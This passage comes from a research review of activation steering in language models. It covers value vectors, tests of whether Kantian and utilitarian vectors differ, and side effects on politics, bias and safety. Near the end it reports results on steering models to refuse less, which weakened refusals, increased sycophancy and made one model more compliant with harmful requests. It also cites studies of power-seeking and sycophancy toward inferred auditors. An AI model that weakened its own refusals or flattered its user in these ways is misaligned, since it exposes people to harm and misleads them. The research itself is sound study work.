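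Yu and colleagues suggest that a single question is a noisy measure and that training has taught instruction-tuned models not to state political positions. The training explanation fits the four models that did not move, which are all instruction-tuned. If such a model puts nearly all its probability on one answer, its average rating will stay the same at every dose. But training cannot explain the six models that moved the wrong way, since four of them are base models without that training. Random noise can't explain them either, because the team calculated each rating directly from the model's probabilities and would get the same number again, though the wording of a single question could still have an odd effect.

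The scoring could also explain this result. The team corrected the Schwartz scores for a general tendency to give high ratings, but this correction isn't possible with a single ideology question. Suppose steering toward care makes a model slightly more liberal, lowering its ideology answer by 0.05, but also makes it favour higher numbers, raising every answer by 0.1. The ideology answer would then rise by 0.05, and the model would look more conservative. Repeating the question with the scale reversed would reveal this bias.

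The question may also be a poor fit for base models. It asks for "your" political views, but a base model only continues a text, and the prompt doesn't specify who is answering. Steering the model toward care may do little to determine which political label that person would choose. Essays or questions on specific policies could still reveal a shift that this question missed, so the zeros don't show that moral steering leaves a model's politics unchanged.

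### Do value vectors form Schwartz's circle?

The transfer test used a single vector, but Schwartz's circle makes a prediction for every pair of values. *Steering Geometry* (Abootorabi, Saghafian and colleagues, 2026) tested a version of the circle with 20 narrower values spaced 18 degrees apart. If steering vectors followed the circle exactly, the cosine between two vectors would be about 0.95 for neighbouring values, 0 for values a quarter of the circle apart, and −1 for opposite values.

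For each value, the team took 200 questions, each with one answer that expressed the value and one neutral answer. They used seven methods to build vectors from these. Before comparing the vectors, they subtracted the average of all 20 from each one to remove the shared component.

In the base version of Qwen3.5-9B, mean-difference vectors had a rank correlation of 0.46 with the circle, and a method based on sparse features reached 0.51. The model's activations on the value-expressing answers alone, without any contrast, gave 0.22. The circle is therefore recognisable but rough, and it is only approximate in human questionnaires too. Within the model family, the correlation rose with size, from 0.25 at 0.8 billion weights to 0.46 at 9 billion, but it was only 0.24 in the instruction-tuned version of the 9-billion model.

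Some of the match may come from the texts, since one argument often expresses several values and related vectors may be computed partly from the same arguments. When Abootorabi and colleagues preferred arguments labelled with only one value, the correlation for mean-difference vectors fell from 0.46 to 0.32, and the baseline also fell, to 0.12. Only about half of the examples in this check had a single label, so it doesn't establish how much the overlap contributes.

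Three of the seven methods adjusted a vector until the model preferred the desired answers, rather than averaging activations. In the base Qwen model, these optimised vectors raised the choice of value-expressing answers by 5.5 to 9.6 percentage points, not far below the 9.4 to 11.7 points of the other methods. Yet their arrangement had no significant correlation with the circle. Optimisation selects any direction that changes the answer, whether or not the model normally uses it to represent the value.

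The methods also differed in their side effects. Abootorabi and colleagues steered toward each value in turn and measured how often the model chose answers expressing each of the other 19. With the methods that start from activations, values close to the target on the circle tended to gain more than distant ones. With optimised vectors, this pattern was weak in Qwen and reversed in Llama-3.1-8B. Two vectors can therefore do about equally well on their target and have different side effects. The Qwen comparison is fairer because in Llama the optimised vectors raised the target by only 6 to 7.5 points, compared with 17.6 for the mean-difference vectors, and so had less effect that could carry over to other values.

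The paper's analysis doesn't establish its further claim that steering toward one value suppresses opposing values. Before looking for this pattern, the researchers subtracted each vector's average effect and each value's average gain. Suppose a vector raises neighbouring values by 8 points and opposing values by 2, with an average of 5. Subtracting that average leaves the neighbours at +3 and the opposites at −3, although the model chose both more often. This could easily happen here, because the vectors were built by contrast with neutral answers and may partly represent a preference for answers that express any value.

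### Cleaner contrasts

A general component of this kind can dominate a set of value vectors. In *VIAS*, Mittal, Anand and colleagues (2026) built vectors for 21 workplace values, such as integrity and innovation. They first compared answers that followed all the values relevant to a scenario with answers that violated all of them. The 21 vectors were nearly identical, with average cosines of 0.91 to 0.94 in three models. Steering with any of them would have pushed the model toward good conduct at work in general.

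The team then wrote two prompts for each scenario, one listing all the relevant values and the other leaving one out. They kept a pair of answers only if the second answer failed on the missing value and both did reasonably well on the others. This reduced the average overlap, ignoring its sign, to between 0.09 and 0.45.

The cleaner vectors still did not control their values separately. Mittal and colleagues divided the improvement in the target value by the average size of the change in the others. The ratio was 0.45 in Phi-3.5-mini, so the other values changed, on average, more than twice as much as the target improved. It was negative in Mistral-7B (−0.14) and Qwen2.5-7B (−0.53), which means that steering made these models comply less with the target value. The test used only 16 scenarios for each value, but the result is a reason not to treat a small cosine as proof that a vector affects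 only its target value.

The prompts used to build a vector can also add a component to it. In *Dual Mechanisms of Value Expression*, Han, Lim and colleagues (2025) made two vectors for each of Schwartz's ten values, one from a model's ordinary answers and one from its answers when told to hold the value. The part common to both vectors matched Schwartz's four broad groups of values fairly well. The part that the instructions added was similar across all ten values and made models follow instructions more readily, even in a translation task, so a "benevolence" vector made from prompts partly represents obedience.

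### A causal graph of a model's values

A researcher can try to work out the structure of a model's values from its behaviour, rather than assume that they follow a human theory. Kang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Are the Values of LLMs Structurally Aligned with Humans?*, did this for Gemma-2B-IT and Llama3-8B-IT, with 17 traits and values that included achievement, empathy and religiosity. They gave each model 100 invented characters to play, plus a condition with no character. In each of these 101 conditions, they amplified 25 sparse features, one at a time, a hundredfold on the words "your values" in the prompt. This produced 2,525 sets of questionnaire scores.

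A standard algorithm turned the scores into a causal graph, in which an arrow from one value to another means that changing the first should change the second. The algorithm links every pair of values, removes a link if the two scores are unrelated once other values are held constant, and then works out the direction of the remaining links. The arrows are reliable only if no outside factor influences several values at once. Here the characters and features probably influenced several values, so an arrow from empathy to resilience may mean only that the same characters raise both. The graph could still predict side effects well.

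Kang and colleagues tested the predictions of each model's value graph on new characters and questions. When a value changed, the values downstream of it in the graph also changed 57 to 74 per cent of the time, depending on the model and the steering method. In a reference graph that GPT-4o drew from Schwartz's theory, downstream values changed 43 to 51 per cent of the time. The test shows that each model's own behaviour predicts its side effects better than GPT-4o's reading of the theory does. Kang and colleagues also conclude that the models' value structures differ from the human one, but the reference graph contains no human data, and some of its items, such as anxiety disorder, are not among Schwartz's values.

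Many changes remained unpredicted. Values not downstream in the model's graph still changed 46 to 56 per cent of the time, compared with 50 to 60 per cent for the reference graph. Any difference in score counted as a change, so a single flipped answer could produce one.

The paper says that the graphs mitigate unexpected side effects, but they do so only by making fewer of the changes unexpected. The team applied both graphs to the same steering runs, so the better graph did not prevent any changes, though it could help a user choose a different feature before steering. Using sparse features instead of characters reduced the changes more clearly. Assigning a character changed an average of 14.6 of the 17 values in Gemma and 7.7 in Llama, compared with 4.3 and 4.2 for a sparse feature. This is not very surprising, since a new name, job and personality can affect a model's answers in many ways.

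### When is movement in a neighbouring value a defect?

Researchers disagree about whether these changes are faults. *Value Portrait* (2025) reports that steering GPT-4o toward power raised its score for achievement by 0.49 and lowered universalism by 1.10, and treats this as evidence that the model understands human values properly. Abootorabi and colleagues also count movement along the circle as a success. But a user who asked only for more power and also got less universalism could call this poor control specificity, in Goyal and Daumé's sense. Kang and colleagues call a change expected if it follows from the model's own graph, but by that standard even a strange side effect is acceptable if it is consistent with the graph.

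Universalism includes concern for the people close to us, whom benevolence is about, so the two values overlap in meaning and don't just tend to occur together. A model that cared more about people in general but stayed indifferent to its user's sick mother would not have become more universalist in any ordinary sense. If a steering vector changed the model's universalism score but not its benevolence score, the vector may represent a phrase rather than the value.

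The link between authority and conservatism, by contrast, is a pattern among people, and it is weaker in some places than in others. A loyal member of a communist party may defer to authority and still be on the far left. If steering toward authority makes a model more conservative, the model may be accurately reproducing a pattern from American text, but conservatism isn't part of what "authority" means. A user who wanted the model to respect a chain of command could reasonably call the change a side effect.

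Side effects on opposing values are harder to judge, because the values conflict only in some situations. Suppose a nurse has to choose between working late to win a promotion and visiting a friend in hospital. Steering toward benevolence should make the model more likely to recommend the visit, which means giving achievement less weight. But benevolence is no reason to advise someone against studying hard for an exam. If steering made the model less likely to recommend studying, that would be a defect, even though the two values are opposed in Schwartz's circle. Questionnaire scores corrected for the average rating can't distinguish the two cases, because they measure only how important a value is relative to the others.

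A side effect that matches the human pattern can still be harmful. Han and colleagues tested their vectors on MACHIAVELLI, a set of text-based games used to measure how often a model seeks power and behaves unethically. Steering toward power increased both, and steering toward benevolence reduced both. A power vector is supposed to increase power-seeking. The extra ethical violations may also reflect how people write about the powerful, but a company that wanted a tougher negotiator would still have to remove them.

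## Does a vector named after an ethical theory control that theory?

Ethical theories allow a sharper test than values do, because they offer rival explanations for the same judgments. A Kantian deontologist judges an act by the rule it follows, while an act utilitarian judges it by the welfare it produces. Both may refuse to deceive a friend, the Kantian because deception treats a person merely as a means, and the utilitarian because the lie would do more harm than good. They disagree when a lie would save a life, but in many everyday cases they reach the same decision and differ only in their reasons. A vector named "Kantian" should therefore make a model's reasons more Kantian, and do so more than a vector named "utilitarian" does.

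In an early experiment, steering seemed to control which ethical theory a model used. Tlaie (2024), in *Exploring and steering the moral compass of Large Language Models*, steered Gemma-2B, a small Google model, toward the activations of a sentence stating that only moral duties matter and away from those of a sentence stating that only consequences do, or the reverse. In a dilemma about a criminal parent, the model recommended reporting the parent in both cases, but its reasons changed. Two larger language models sorted the answers into eight schools of ethics, and each direction of steering increased the share of answers in the intended school.

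The evidence comes from one dilemma, with five samples at each of the model's 18 layers. Each answer received a single label, so an answer that applied both theories more strongly would have counted for only one of them. Tlaie reports less "spillover" into other schools than with Turner and colleagues' method, but single labels can't show this kind of spillover.

### What the usual baselines miss

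Researchers usually compare a steering vector with no steering, to test whether steering changes the text, and with random vectors of the same size, to test whether the vector's direction matters as well as its size. Neither comparison shows that the vector changes the text through the concept it is named after.

Suppose a researcher builds a Kantian vector by subtracting activations under a neutral instruction from activations under an instruction to reason as a Kantian. Unlike the neutral instruction, the Kantian one asks for an ethical theory, and for Kantianism in particular. If the vector mostly encodes the general request for an ethical theory, the model may talk more about both duties and welfare, and its Kantian and utilitarian scores may each rise by 0.2. A random vector, which doesn't encode that request, might leave both scores unchanged. The Kantian score would then be 0.2 higher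 than with no steering or with a random vector, even though the Kantian vector hadn't favored Kantianism over utilitarianism.

Shi's (2026) results in *Rule vs. Consequence* leave this possibility open. In each of three models, Shi found a direction that separates questions about a rule ("given the social rule that…") from questions about outcomes. Adding this direction while Qwen2.5-7B judged whether actions were acceptable shifted the verdict more than twice as far as adding either of two random vectors. But steering in the positive direction made "acceptable" more likely in all four groups of questions, whether they mentioned rules or outcomes and whether the right answer was yes or no. A vector for some other way of framing moral questions might have had the same effect, but the experiment didn't test one. Shi cautions that a model whose activations separate the two kinds of question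 has distinguished two ways of being asked, without adopting a moral theory. Probes for whole theories have a similar weakness. Xu, Rusnak and Kaplan (2026), in *Probing Ethical Framework Representations in Large Language Models*, found that these probes partly depend on the wording of benchmark templates.

Outside ethics, too, a steering vector can have a much larger effect than a random vector without being specific to its task. In *When Does Activation Steering Change What a Model Computes From?*, Shih, Winnicki and Darve (2026) steered a Qwen model to turn verbs from the present tense into the past. They measured each vector's effect as a share of the gain from copying in activations from a prompt with correct examples. The intended vector scored 0.54 and a random vector of equal size scored 0.18, but an equally large vector built for a different task scored at least 0.61. In a Llama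 model that translated English into Spanish, the intended vector was specific to its task: it scored 0.82, and no other vector scored more than 0.09.

### The competing-target test

*Steering Vectors for Competing Ethical Frameworks Are Interchangeable* (Xu and Sun, 2026) proposes a stricter comparison, the competing-target test. A researcher builds vectors for two competing theories with the same method and data, scores every answer for both theories, and uses each vector as the control for the other. Anything the two instructions share, such as the request to apply a theory at all, should affect both vectors equally and cancel out.

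The test used Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, OLMo-3-7B-Instruct and Qwen3.5-9B, three open models with 7 to 9 billion weights. Each model received 64 moral dilemmas and scenarios, once with a neutral instruction to give a decision with reasons, and again with an instruction to apply a theory, which it defined. The vector for that theory was the average difference between the activations under the two instructions, measured at the final token of the prompt in layer 20 of 32. Two other methods of calculating the vectors, one based on a probe, produced almost the same directions.

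The team then added the vectors while the models responded to new situations. Another model, Qwen3.5-27B, gave each answer 0, 1 or 2 points on each of three criteria: whether it used the theory's standard, whether it applied that standard to the situation, and whether the standard supported the conclusion. The total was divided by six to give a score between 0 and 1. Naming the theory alone earned no points.

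Let Y_K be the Kantian score and Y_U the utilitarian score, and let v_K and v_U be the two vectors. The specificity of the pair is

½ [Y_K(v_K) − Y_K(v_U)] + ½ [Y_U(v_U) − Y_U(v_K)]

where Y_K(v_U), for example, is the Kantian score of answers steered with the utilitarian vector. If each vector raises both scores by 0.2, both brackets are zero and so is the specificity. Averaging the brackets also guards against a vector that is merely stronger. A Kantian vector that raised both scores more than its rival did would inflate the Kantian bracket and deflate the utilitarian one.

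Xu and Sun set the smallest useful specificity at 1/12, or half a point on the six-point rubric. An experiment with too little data can easily miss a difference, so they counted a pair of vectors as below this margin only if the upper 95 per cent confidence bound on its specificity was under 1/12. They also prompted the model with the same instructions to check that the scores could distinguish the theories at all.

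### Prompts separated the theories, but vectors did not

Prompting passed this check easily. Naming or defining a theory in the prompt raised that theory's score and lowered the other theory's, with specificity between about 0.75 and 1 in every model.

In one situation, a teacher suspects a student of cheating and can either follow the school's policy or falsify evidence. OLMo's unsteered answer scored 0.83 for both Kantianism and utilitarianism. When the prompt asked for Kantian reasoning, the Kantian score rose to 1 and the utilitarian score fell to 0. Steering with either vector left both scores at 0.83. The steered answers were nearly the same as the unsteered one, and the answer under the Kantian vector ended by mentioning the school's reputation, which sounds more like a consequence than a duty.

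The same was true on average over 32 held-out situations. The specificity of the vectors was 0.02 in Llama, 0.01 in OLMo and 0.00 in Qwen, and no upper bound exceeded 0.035. The Kantian and utilitarian vectors produced the same answer word for word in 5 per cent of pairs in Llama, 8 per cent in OLMo and 33 per cent in Qwen. These matches don't depend on anyone's scoring. In Llama and OLMo, nearly all of the identical answers differed from the unsteered answer, so both vectors had made the same change. In Qwen, most of them were the same as the unsteered answer, so they mainly show that the steering was weak.

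Weak steering limits all of this first experiment. The strongest push was only a sixth to a half as large as the average change the instruction causes at that layer. In 14 of the 15 cases Xu and Sun checked, the total change in the two scores was below 1/12, which left the vectors little room to differ from each other by 1/12. The result shows that these vectors did not control the theories at these strengths, but it is weaker evidence about what a stronger push would do.

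Another weakness is that no human rated the answers. Claude Opus 4.6 rescored a subset and put every pair of vectors it checked in the same class, below the margin. But its Kantian scores correlated only weakly with the main scorer's (0.22 to 0.34, compared with 0.43 to 0.68 for the utilitarian scores). Scorers that agree this weakly can still detect an effect as large as prompting's, but they could miss a small difference between two vectors.

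The experiment also shows how a vector can look useful by luck. On the four situations the team used to develop the method, three settings raised the score for the vector's own theory by 0.09 to 0.10 and passed a usefulness test that included a comparison with random vectors. On the first eight held-out situations, all three slightly lowered that score.

### Stronger pushes and a comparison with tone

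In a further experiment, Xu and Sun applied vectors at their natural size, which matches the average change the instruction causes, and at twice that size. They also built vectors for an optimistic and a pessimistic tone to see whether any vectors made this way could pass the test. The table gives the specificity of each pair on the first eight held-out situations. Values above about 0.083 reach the margin.

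| Pair of vectors | Size | Llama | OLMo | Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theories, instructions with definitions | natural | 0.03 | 0.02 | 0.02 |
| Theories, instructions with names only | natural | 0.03 | 0.12 | 0.08 |
| Tones, instructions with names only | natural | 0.05 | 0.17 | 0.11 |
| Theories, instructions with definitions | double | 0.06 | 0.14 | 0.05 |
| Tones, instructions with names only | double | 0.28 | 0.22 | 0.28 |

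When doubled in size, the tone vectors reached the margin in all three models, and each one moved answers toward its own tone. Their specificity was 25% to 40% of what prompting for a tone achieved. So the method can produce vectors that separate competing targets, and the test can detect that separation.

The theory vectors reached the margin only in OLMo, where the utilitarian vector lowered the utilitarian score and the Kantian vector lowered it further. The formula counts this difference as specificity, although a user would want the utilitarian vector to raise the score. With the vectors at double size, the text also fell below the study's quality limits.

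The contrast with tone is less clear than it appears in the double-size rows. At natural size, vectors built from names alone did only a little worse for theories than for tones. With just eight situations, the specificity of several theory pairs could also have been above or below the margin. There is therefore good evidence that the weak vectors are interchangeable, while the stronger ones were clearly much worse than prompting but not always shown to be equivalent to each other. Tones may also be easier to separate, whatever the vectors have in common, because optimism and pessimism are opposites and an answer can hardly score high on both. OLMo's answer about the cheating student, by comparison, scored 0.83 for both theories.

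Ha, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Empathy Is Steerable but Multi-Axial*, made vectors from replies to people seeking emotional support rather than from instructions. For each aspect of empathy, they subtracted the average activation for replies low on that aspect from the average for replies high on it. In Llama-3.1-8B, the vector for asking questions raised the question score by 0.57 on a scale from 0 to 2 and lowered the score for emotional acknowledgement by 0.23. The acknowledgement vector raised its own score by 0.08 and barely affected questions. By Xu and Sun's formula, this pair would have a specificity of about 0.22 on a scale from 0 to 1, well above 1/12. But the drop in acknowledgement increases the specificity, even though someone who wanted a chatbot to be both curious and warm would call it a side effect. The competing-target test shows whether two vectors do different things,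 and a vector that passes may still have unwanted effects.

### The shared and specific parts

Any two vectors can be split into what they share and what separates them:

v_K = s + d and v_U = s − d

where s = (v_K + v_U)/2 is the shared component and d = (v_K − v_U)/2 is the specific component. Suppose both vectors have length 1 and their cosine is 0.875. Then

|d|² = (1 − 0.875)/2 = 0.0625, so |d| = 0.25

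|s|² = (1 + 0.875)/2 = 0.9375, so |s| ≈ 0.97

The shared and specific components are perpendicular, so their squared lengths add up to 1. The specific component accounts for 6.25 per cent of the vector's squared length and the shared component for the rest. This example is close to the real vectors, which had average cosines of 0.85 to 0.90. The tone vectors had cosines of only 0.2 to 0.5.

A push of 4 units along v_K therefore moves the activation about 3.9 units along s and only 1 unit along d. Moving it 4 units along d this way would take a push of 16 units, which would also move it about 15.5 units along s. Pushing harder along v_K is an inefficient way to make a model more Kantian, and it is likely to damage the text before it has that effect.

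The length of each part alone doesn't show how much it matters, because later layers can amplify a small part. *Playing Devil's Advocate* (2026) makes this point about vectors that reduce sycophancy, a model's tendency to agree with its user. Supporting the claim that d has little influence on the answers therefore requires experiments that add s and d separately, which Xu and Sun also ran.

### Is the shared part a request?

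Xu and Sun interpret the shared component, s, as a request to apply some ethical framework. To check this, they measured how activations changed when the prompt asked the model to apply an unnamed ethical framework, and when it instead contained a non-moral paragraph as long as the definitions. In every model, s was closer to the direction for the unnamed framework than to the direction for the non-moral paragraph, so it doesn't just reflect a longer prompt. The vectors for virtue ethics and two theories that base morality on agreement between people had the same component. At every layer, the squared length of the shared part was at least six times that of the theory-specific part.

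The request doesn't seem specifically moral. Instructions to take an economic or legal perspective share their own component, whose cosine with s was about 0.7. The request may be better described as "answer from a stated point of view", which fits Han and colleagues' finding that value vectors made from prompts partly represent obedience.

*How Do LLMs Distinguish Normative Ethical Frameworks Internally?* reports that in 13 open models the directions for six moral systems are geometrically distinct but can substitute for one another when researchers intervene with them. This agrees with the main finding, but the paper interprets it differently, describing what the systems share as endorsement, or roughly how far the model approves of something. Approval of an act is different from a request for a theory, though a vector could carry both. Steering results alone can't distinguish these possibilities.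 *On the Non-Identifiability of Steering Vectors in Large Language Models* (2026) concludes that behaviour by itself doesn't show which concept a vector represents, because quite different vectors can have the same effect on the text.

Adding s alone moved answers toward the Kantian side in all three models, by a seventh to a third of prompting's effect. If s were only a request for some theory, it should have favoured neither. Part of the shift was ordinary disruption, since random vectors of the same size also moved answers that way, by about a tenth of prompting's effect. They lowered the utilitarian score and left the Kantian score unchanged, so a model can look more Kantian just because something disturbed it. The effect of s was clearly larger than a random vector's only in OLMo.

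Political vectors could have a similar shared component. A vector made by subtracting a neutral prompt from "answer as a conservative" would probably also push the model toward partisan talk in general, and so would a liberal vector made the same way. Kim and colleagues' left-right probes should have less of this problem because their training compared politicians with one another rather than with a neutral text.

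### Steering along the difference

Discarding s and pushing along d alone, at its natural size, recovered only about a tenth of prompting's effect, no more than a random vector the size of the full theory vectors. Larger pushes along d recovered a quarter to four tenths before the text fell below the quality limits, while random vectors of comparable size recovered at most an eighth. At eight times its natural size, d recovered close to half of prompting's effect in Llama and Qwen, but coherence or factual accuracy dropped too far, and OLMo's answers ran on until they hit the length limit.

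This is the best evidence in the study that a direction can carry some of the difference between the theories, but it depends on the scorer. The two scorers disagreed about several pushes in Llama and OLMo, including pushes along d toward the Kantian side, which Claude Opus 4.6 scored as having no effect or the wrong effect.

Even copying a prompted model's exact activations at one token didn't reproduce the effect of prompting. Xu and Sun gave a model the neutral instruction and replaced the activations at the last token of the prompt, at every layer, with those it would have had under the Kantian or utilitarian instruction. This necessarily made the probabilities for the first word of the answer identical to those under prompting, but the full answers recovered at most a tenth of prompting's effect. A likely reason is that a prompted model can attend to the words of the ethical instruction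 each time it generates a new word, while the altered model has only the neutral instruction in its prompt.

These results cover only two theories, small models, English text and steering by simple vector addition. Trained interventions might separate the theories better. The rubric scores only the reasons in an answer, so the study doesn't show whether steering changes the verdict when the theories disagree, for example about a lie that saves a life.

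### Calibrated control, measured by name

Yuan, Zhang and Kasneci (2026), in *Where Paths Split*, report much better control of the same two theories. A user of their method can ask for 70 per cent utilitarian and 30 per cent deontological reasoning and get roughly that mix. In Llama-2-7B-chat, the measured share was within five percentage points of the requested one at all 11 settings. Control was less exact in Vicuna and Yi-1.5, where the largest errors were about 14 and 20 points.

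Yuan and colleagues first find attention heads that help predict moral labels for both theories, and feed-forward units that align with the first token of "utilitarianism" or "deontology". They then block the signal from the shared heads to the units for the unwanted theory, record the resulting activations, and extract from them a pair of directions that distinguish the theories. At each step of the answer, they change the activation just enough for its readings along the two directions to have the requested ratio.

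The way they measure success is very different from Xu and Sun's. The prompt tells the model to give a one-sentence reason that begins "From a", followed by the name of one of the two theories and the word "perspective". The utilitarian share is

p(utilitarianism) / [p(utilitarianism) + p(deontology)]

where each p is the probability of the first token of that name, right after "From a". This gives a clean, continuous number, but it measures which theory the model names. Any effect that makes both names more likely in proportion cancels out, so the measure can't detect a component that the theories share. The prompt has also already asked for a theory, so the steering only has to choose between two names. Some of the units in the method owe their selection to their alignment with the very tokens that the measure counts.

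Steering could control only the word that names the theory, while the model's usual prompt-following supplies a matching reason. Once the model has written "From a utilitarian perspective", those words become part of the text it continues and work much like an instruction. Xu and Sun found that instructions separate the theories very well.

Yuan and colleagues had people check 100 sentences each from Llama and Vicuna, and the reason matched the named theory in 81 per cent of Llama's sentences and 85 per cent of Vicuna's. We would expect this result whether steering controlled the reasoning or only the name. Some reasons, such as "he broke a promise and hurt her", would fit either name, and the raters didn't judge the same reasons with the names swapped.

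A test that leaves out the theories' names gives better evidence of real control. The model had to choose between never violating rights or duties (option A) and maximising overall welfare (option B). In 495 samples at each setting, its choices closely matched the requested share, with 47 per cent for welfare at a setting of 50, and 0 and 100 per cent at the extremes. The steering evidently affected more than the word "utilitarianism". But the test used only one abstract question, and duty was always option A, so a push toward one letter would have produced the same result. The test also doesn't show how the model would reason about a particular case.

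The different measures probably explain much of the disagreement, but the interventions differ too. Yuan and colleagues' directions separate one theory from the other, so they resemble d more than v_K, and Xu and Sun also got their best results along d. Yuan and colleagues also adjust the push at each word, which Xu and Sun did not try, and apply it at many layers. The number of layers may matter less, because adding Xu and Sun's theory vectors at three layers at once had an effect like that of a larger push at one layer. Consistent with Xu and Sun's results, control in Llama nearly disappeared when Yuan and colleagues replaced their recordings with activations from prompts that named each theory. At a setting of 0 per cent utilitarian, the measured share was still 50 per cent.

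To settle this, researchers could apply Yuan and colleagues' steering while a model answers a neutral prompt in free text, then score every answer for both theories. If the scores diverged as they do under prompting, the method would control moral reasoning, and Xu and Sun's failure would be due to their simpler vectors. If the scores did not diverge, the calibrated percentages would mostly reflect which theory the model names. An easier check would be to delete the opening phrase from Yuan and colleagues' existing sentences and ask people to guess the theory from the reason alone.

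## Do sentiment, toxicity, truthfulness and refusals move as well?

A developer who steers a model's politics or morals needs to know whether the model has also become ruder, less truthful or more willing to help with something harmful. Few studies seem to have measured this directly, and most check general ability instead. Yu and colleagues used a knowledge exam, and *On the Context Sensitivity of LLM Moral Judgment* (2026) tested its consequentialist, emotional and relational vectors on general knowledge, language and moral questions. Accuracy stayed high at strengths that changed moral judgments as intended. Stronger steering with the consequentialist and emotional vectors lowered accuracy on the moral questions, while the relational vector did little harm. A model could pass these tests and still be rude or make things up. Tam's steered model, for example, invented political authorities.

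### A push toward morality that increased bias

The most direct evidence comes from an appendix to *SteeringSafety* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark that measures side effects across many behaviours. The team steered three small instruction-tuned models toward the correct answers to short ethical dilemmas. Qwen-2.5-7B hardly improved, Gemma-2-2B improved moderately, and Llama-3.1-8B improved by up to 21.2 per cent.

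Two of the five steering methods made Llama contradict a supplied text less often but make more false claims when answering from memory. They also led it to give more stereotyped answers about demographic groups and do worse on a test of whether it rejects toxic statements about them. Siu and colleagues call this counterintuitive, since a more moral model should be less biased. The dilemmas need not involve any demographic group, so perhaps there was no strong reason to expect less bias, but that doesn't explain why bias increased.

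A test of general ability would not have shown this. When the team steered Llama toward morality and asked it questions about long documents, no steering method changed its accuracy by more than 2.8 percentage points.

Political vectors could affect a model's rejection of other people's toxic statements differently from its own use of toxic language. *Beyond Multiple Choice* (2025) gives some idea of how easily tone and toxicity move, although its vectors targeted them deliberately. In summaries written by an 8-billion-weight Llama model, sentiment rose and fell steadily with steering strength, but toxic language appeared only at high strengths, where the text was already badly degraded. The paper attributes this resistance to safety training, so base models, which have none, may be less resistant. A political vector that overlaps with sentiment could therefore change a model's tone at ordinary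 strengths, while toxic language seems more likely at strengths that also degrade the text.

### Steering safety and measuring everything else

The main experiments in *SteeringSafety* test the reverse effect, whether steering other behaviours changes a model's moral and political answers. Siu and colleagues steered the same three models to refuse less, hallucinate less or show less social bias, then measured the effects on 18 datasets. Some contained moral dilemmas or pairs of left- and right-leaning statements, from which the model had to choose the one it agreed with. Others measured social behaviours, such as sycophancy, claiming human traits, favouring particular brands and trying to keep the user talking.

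The team summarised the side effects in an entanglement score:

E = √[(1/n) × Σ(y′ᵢ − yᵢ)²]

Here yᵢ is the model's score on dataset i without steering, y′ᵢ is its score with steering, and n is the number of datasets outside the steered group. Suppose steering changes one of four scores by 20 points and doesn't change the other three. The average change is 5 points, but the entanglement is √(400/4) = 10. If all four scores had changed by 5 points, the entanglement would be 5. One large side effect therefore counts for more than several small ones that add up to the same total. Squaring also removes the sign, so an improvement counts as much as damage of the same size.

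The table shows entanglement in percentage points across the three models. It leaves out political views because a shift to the left or right is not in itself harmful, so "moral judgment" covers only the dilemmas.

| Behaviour measured | Steered to refuse less | Steered to hallucinate less | Steered to be less biased |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social behaviours | 12.9 | 4.2 | 3.7 |
| Moral judgment | 9.7 | 6.9 | 3.4 |
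| Honesty and common misconceptions | 6.6 | 3.1 | 3.1 |
| Hallucination | 3.2 | – | 2.2 |
| Social bias | 2.8 | 2.9 | – |
| Refusal | – | 0.8 | 0.7 |
| Reasoning | 0.9 | 1.1 | 0.8 |

Steering changed social behaviours and moral judgment the most and hardly changed reasoning. It can also weaken refusals, and steering deliberately to weaken them had the largest side effects, especially on sycophancy and on attempts to keep the user talking. The effect on moral judgment depended on the model: Llama became much less accurate on moral dilemmas, while Qwen barely changed.

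The entanglement mostly made the model worse. Of 990 individual changes, 515 were harmful, 343 were beneficial and 132 were zero. The harmful changes were also larger on average, making up 84.3 per cent of the sum of squared changes. The main exception was that weakening refusals mostly improved scores on honesty and common misconceptions.

Part of the difference between social behaviours and reasoning may come from the tests. GPT-4o judged the social behaviours from free text, while the reasoning tests needed only a letter. Steering could change the wording of a reply a great deal without changing which letter is most probable. *Automatically Finding and Validating Unexpected Side-Effects of Interventions on Language Models* (2026) points out that many evaluations reduce an answer to a single token in this way. But the moral dilemmas were also multiple-choice, and their answers changed a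 lot, so the format can't fully explain the difference. GPT-4o's judgments of social behaviour also agree less well with human judgments than the automatic judgments of refusal and factual accuracy do, and Siu and colleagues treat the social behaviour results as trends rather than precise measurements.

Siu and colleagues also tried steering only when a prompt resembled the kind they wanted to affect. This usually gave a better balance between the intended effect and the side effects. But Llama still became more biased, less accurate on the dilemmas and more likely to comply with harmful requests when they steered it away from contradicting supplied texts.

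### Political views moved in both directions

Steering against hallucination also shifted political answers, by up to 25 per cent toward the right and up to 28 per cent toward the left. Steering models to stick to a supplied text moved Gemma left and Llama right. The shifts were especially large without the filter that normally discards vectors that disturb the model's predictions on ordinary instructions.

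The political measurements have a problem specific to these two models. Across the steered runs with the filter on, Llama gave neither of the permitted answers to 66.7 per cent of the political questions and Gemma to 35.1 per cent, compared with 0.1 per cent for Qwen. Siu and colleagues therefore ignored what the models wrote and compared the probabilities of the two permitted letters. This always gives an answer, but if a model was about to write something else, both letters may have been very improbable. A slight preference for the letter A could then look like a political opinion.

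Some of the invalid answers may come from an ordinary reluctance to take sides rather than from steering. Even so, the results are better evidence of which letter a model leans toward than of what it would tell a user. More random choices could also explain Llama's shift to the right if it started on the left, as most models do, but they could explain Gemma's shift to the left only if it started out preferring the right-leaning statements.

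Changes in sycophancy could affect political scores too. *Political Bias Audits of LLMs Capture Sycophancy to the Inferred Auditor* (2026) found that six models leaned left on standard questionnaires, but that their answers depended on who seemed to be asking. The answers shifted toward a right-leaning asker about eight times as strongly as toward a left-leaning one. The models that started furthest left also moved furthest right (a correlation of 0.80), which the paper interprets as a sign that they were adapting to their audience. This is weak evidence, because there were only six models and a model that starts further left has more room to move right. But if a model's political answers partly depend on who seems to be asking, steering that changes its sycophancy could change its political score without changing its underlying political views.

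### Does training for truth make a model lean left?

An earlier experiment suggested a more systematic link between truthfulness and politics. In *On the Relationship between Truth and Political Bias in Language Models*, Fulay, Brannon and colleagues (2024) used ordinary training rather than steering to make reward models prefer true statements to false ones. A reward model scores text, and developers can use the scores to train a chatbot toward higher-scoring answers.

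The team trained base models of three sizes, from 160 million to 6.9 billion weights, on four collections of true and false statements. These covered common misconceptions, facts from Wikipedia, science questions, and simple facts and falsehoods written by other language models. The trained models then scored 13,855 pairs of political statements, each with a left-leaning and a right-leaning view on the same topic. The left-leaning statements had the higher average score in 11 of the 12 combinations of model size and collection, and the gap usually grew with model size.

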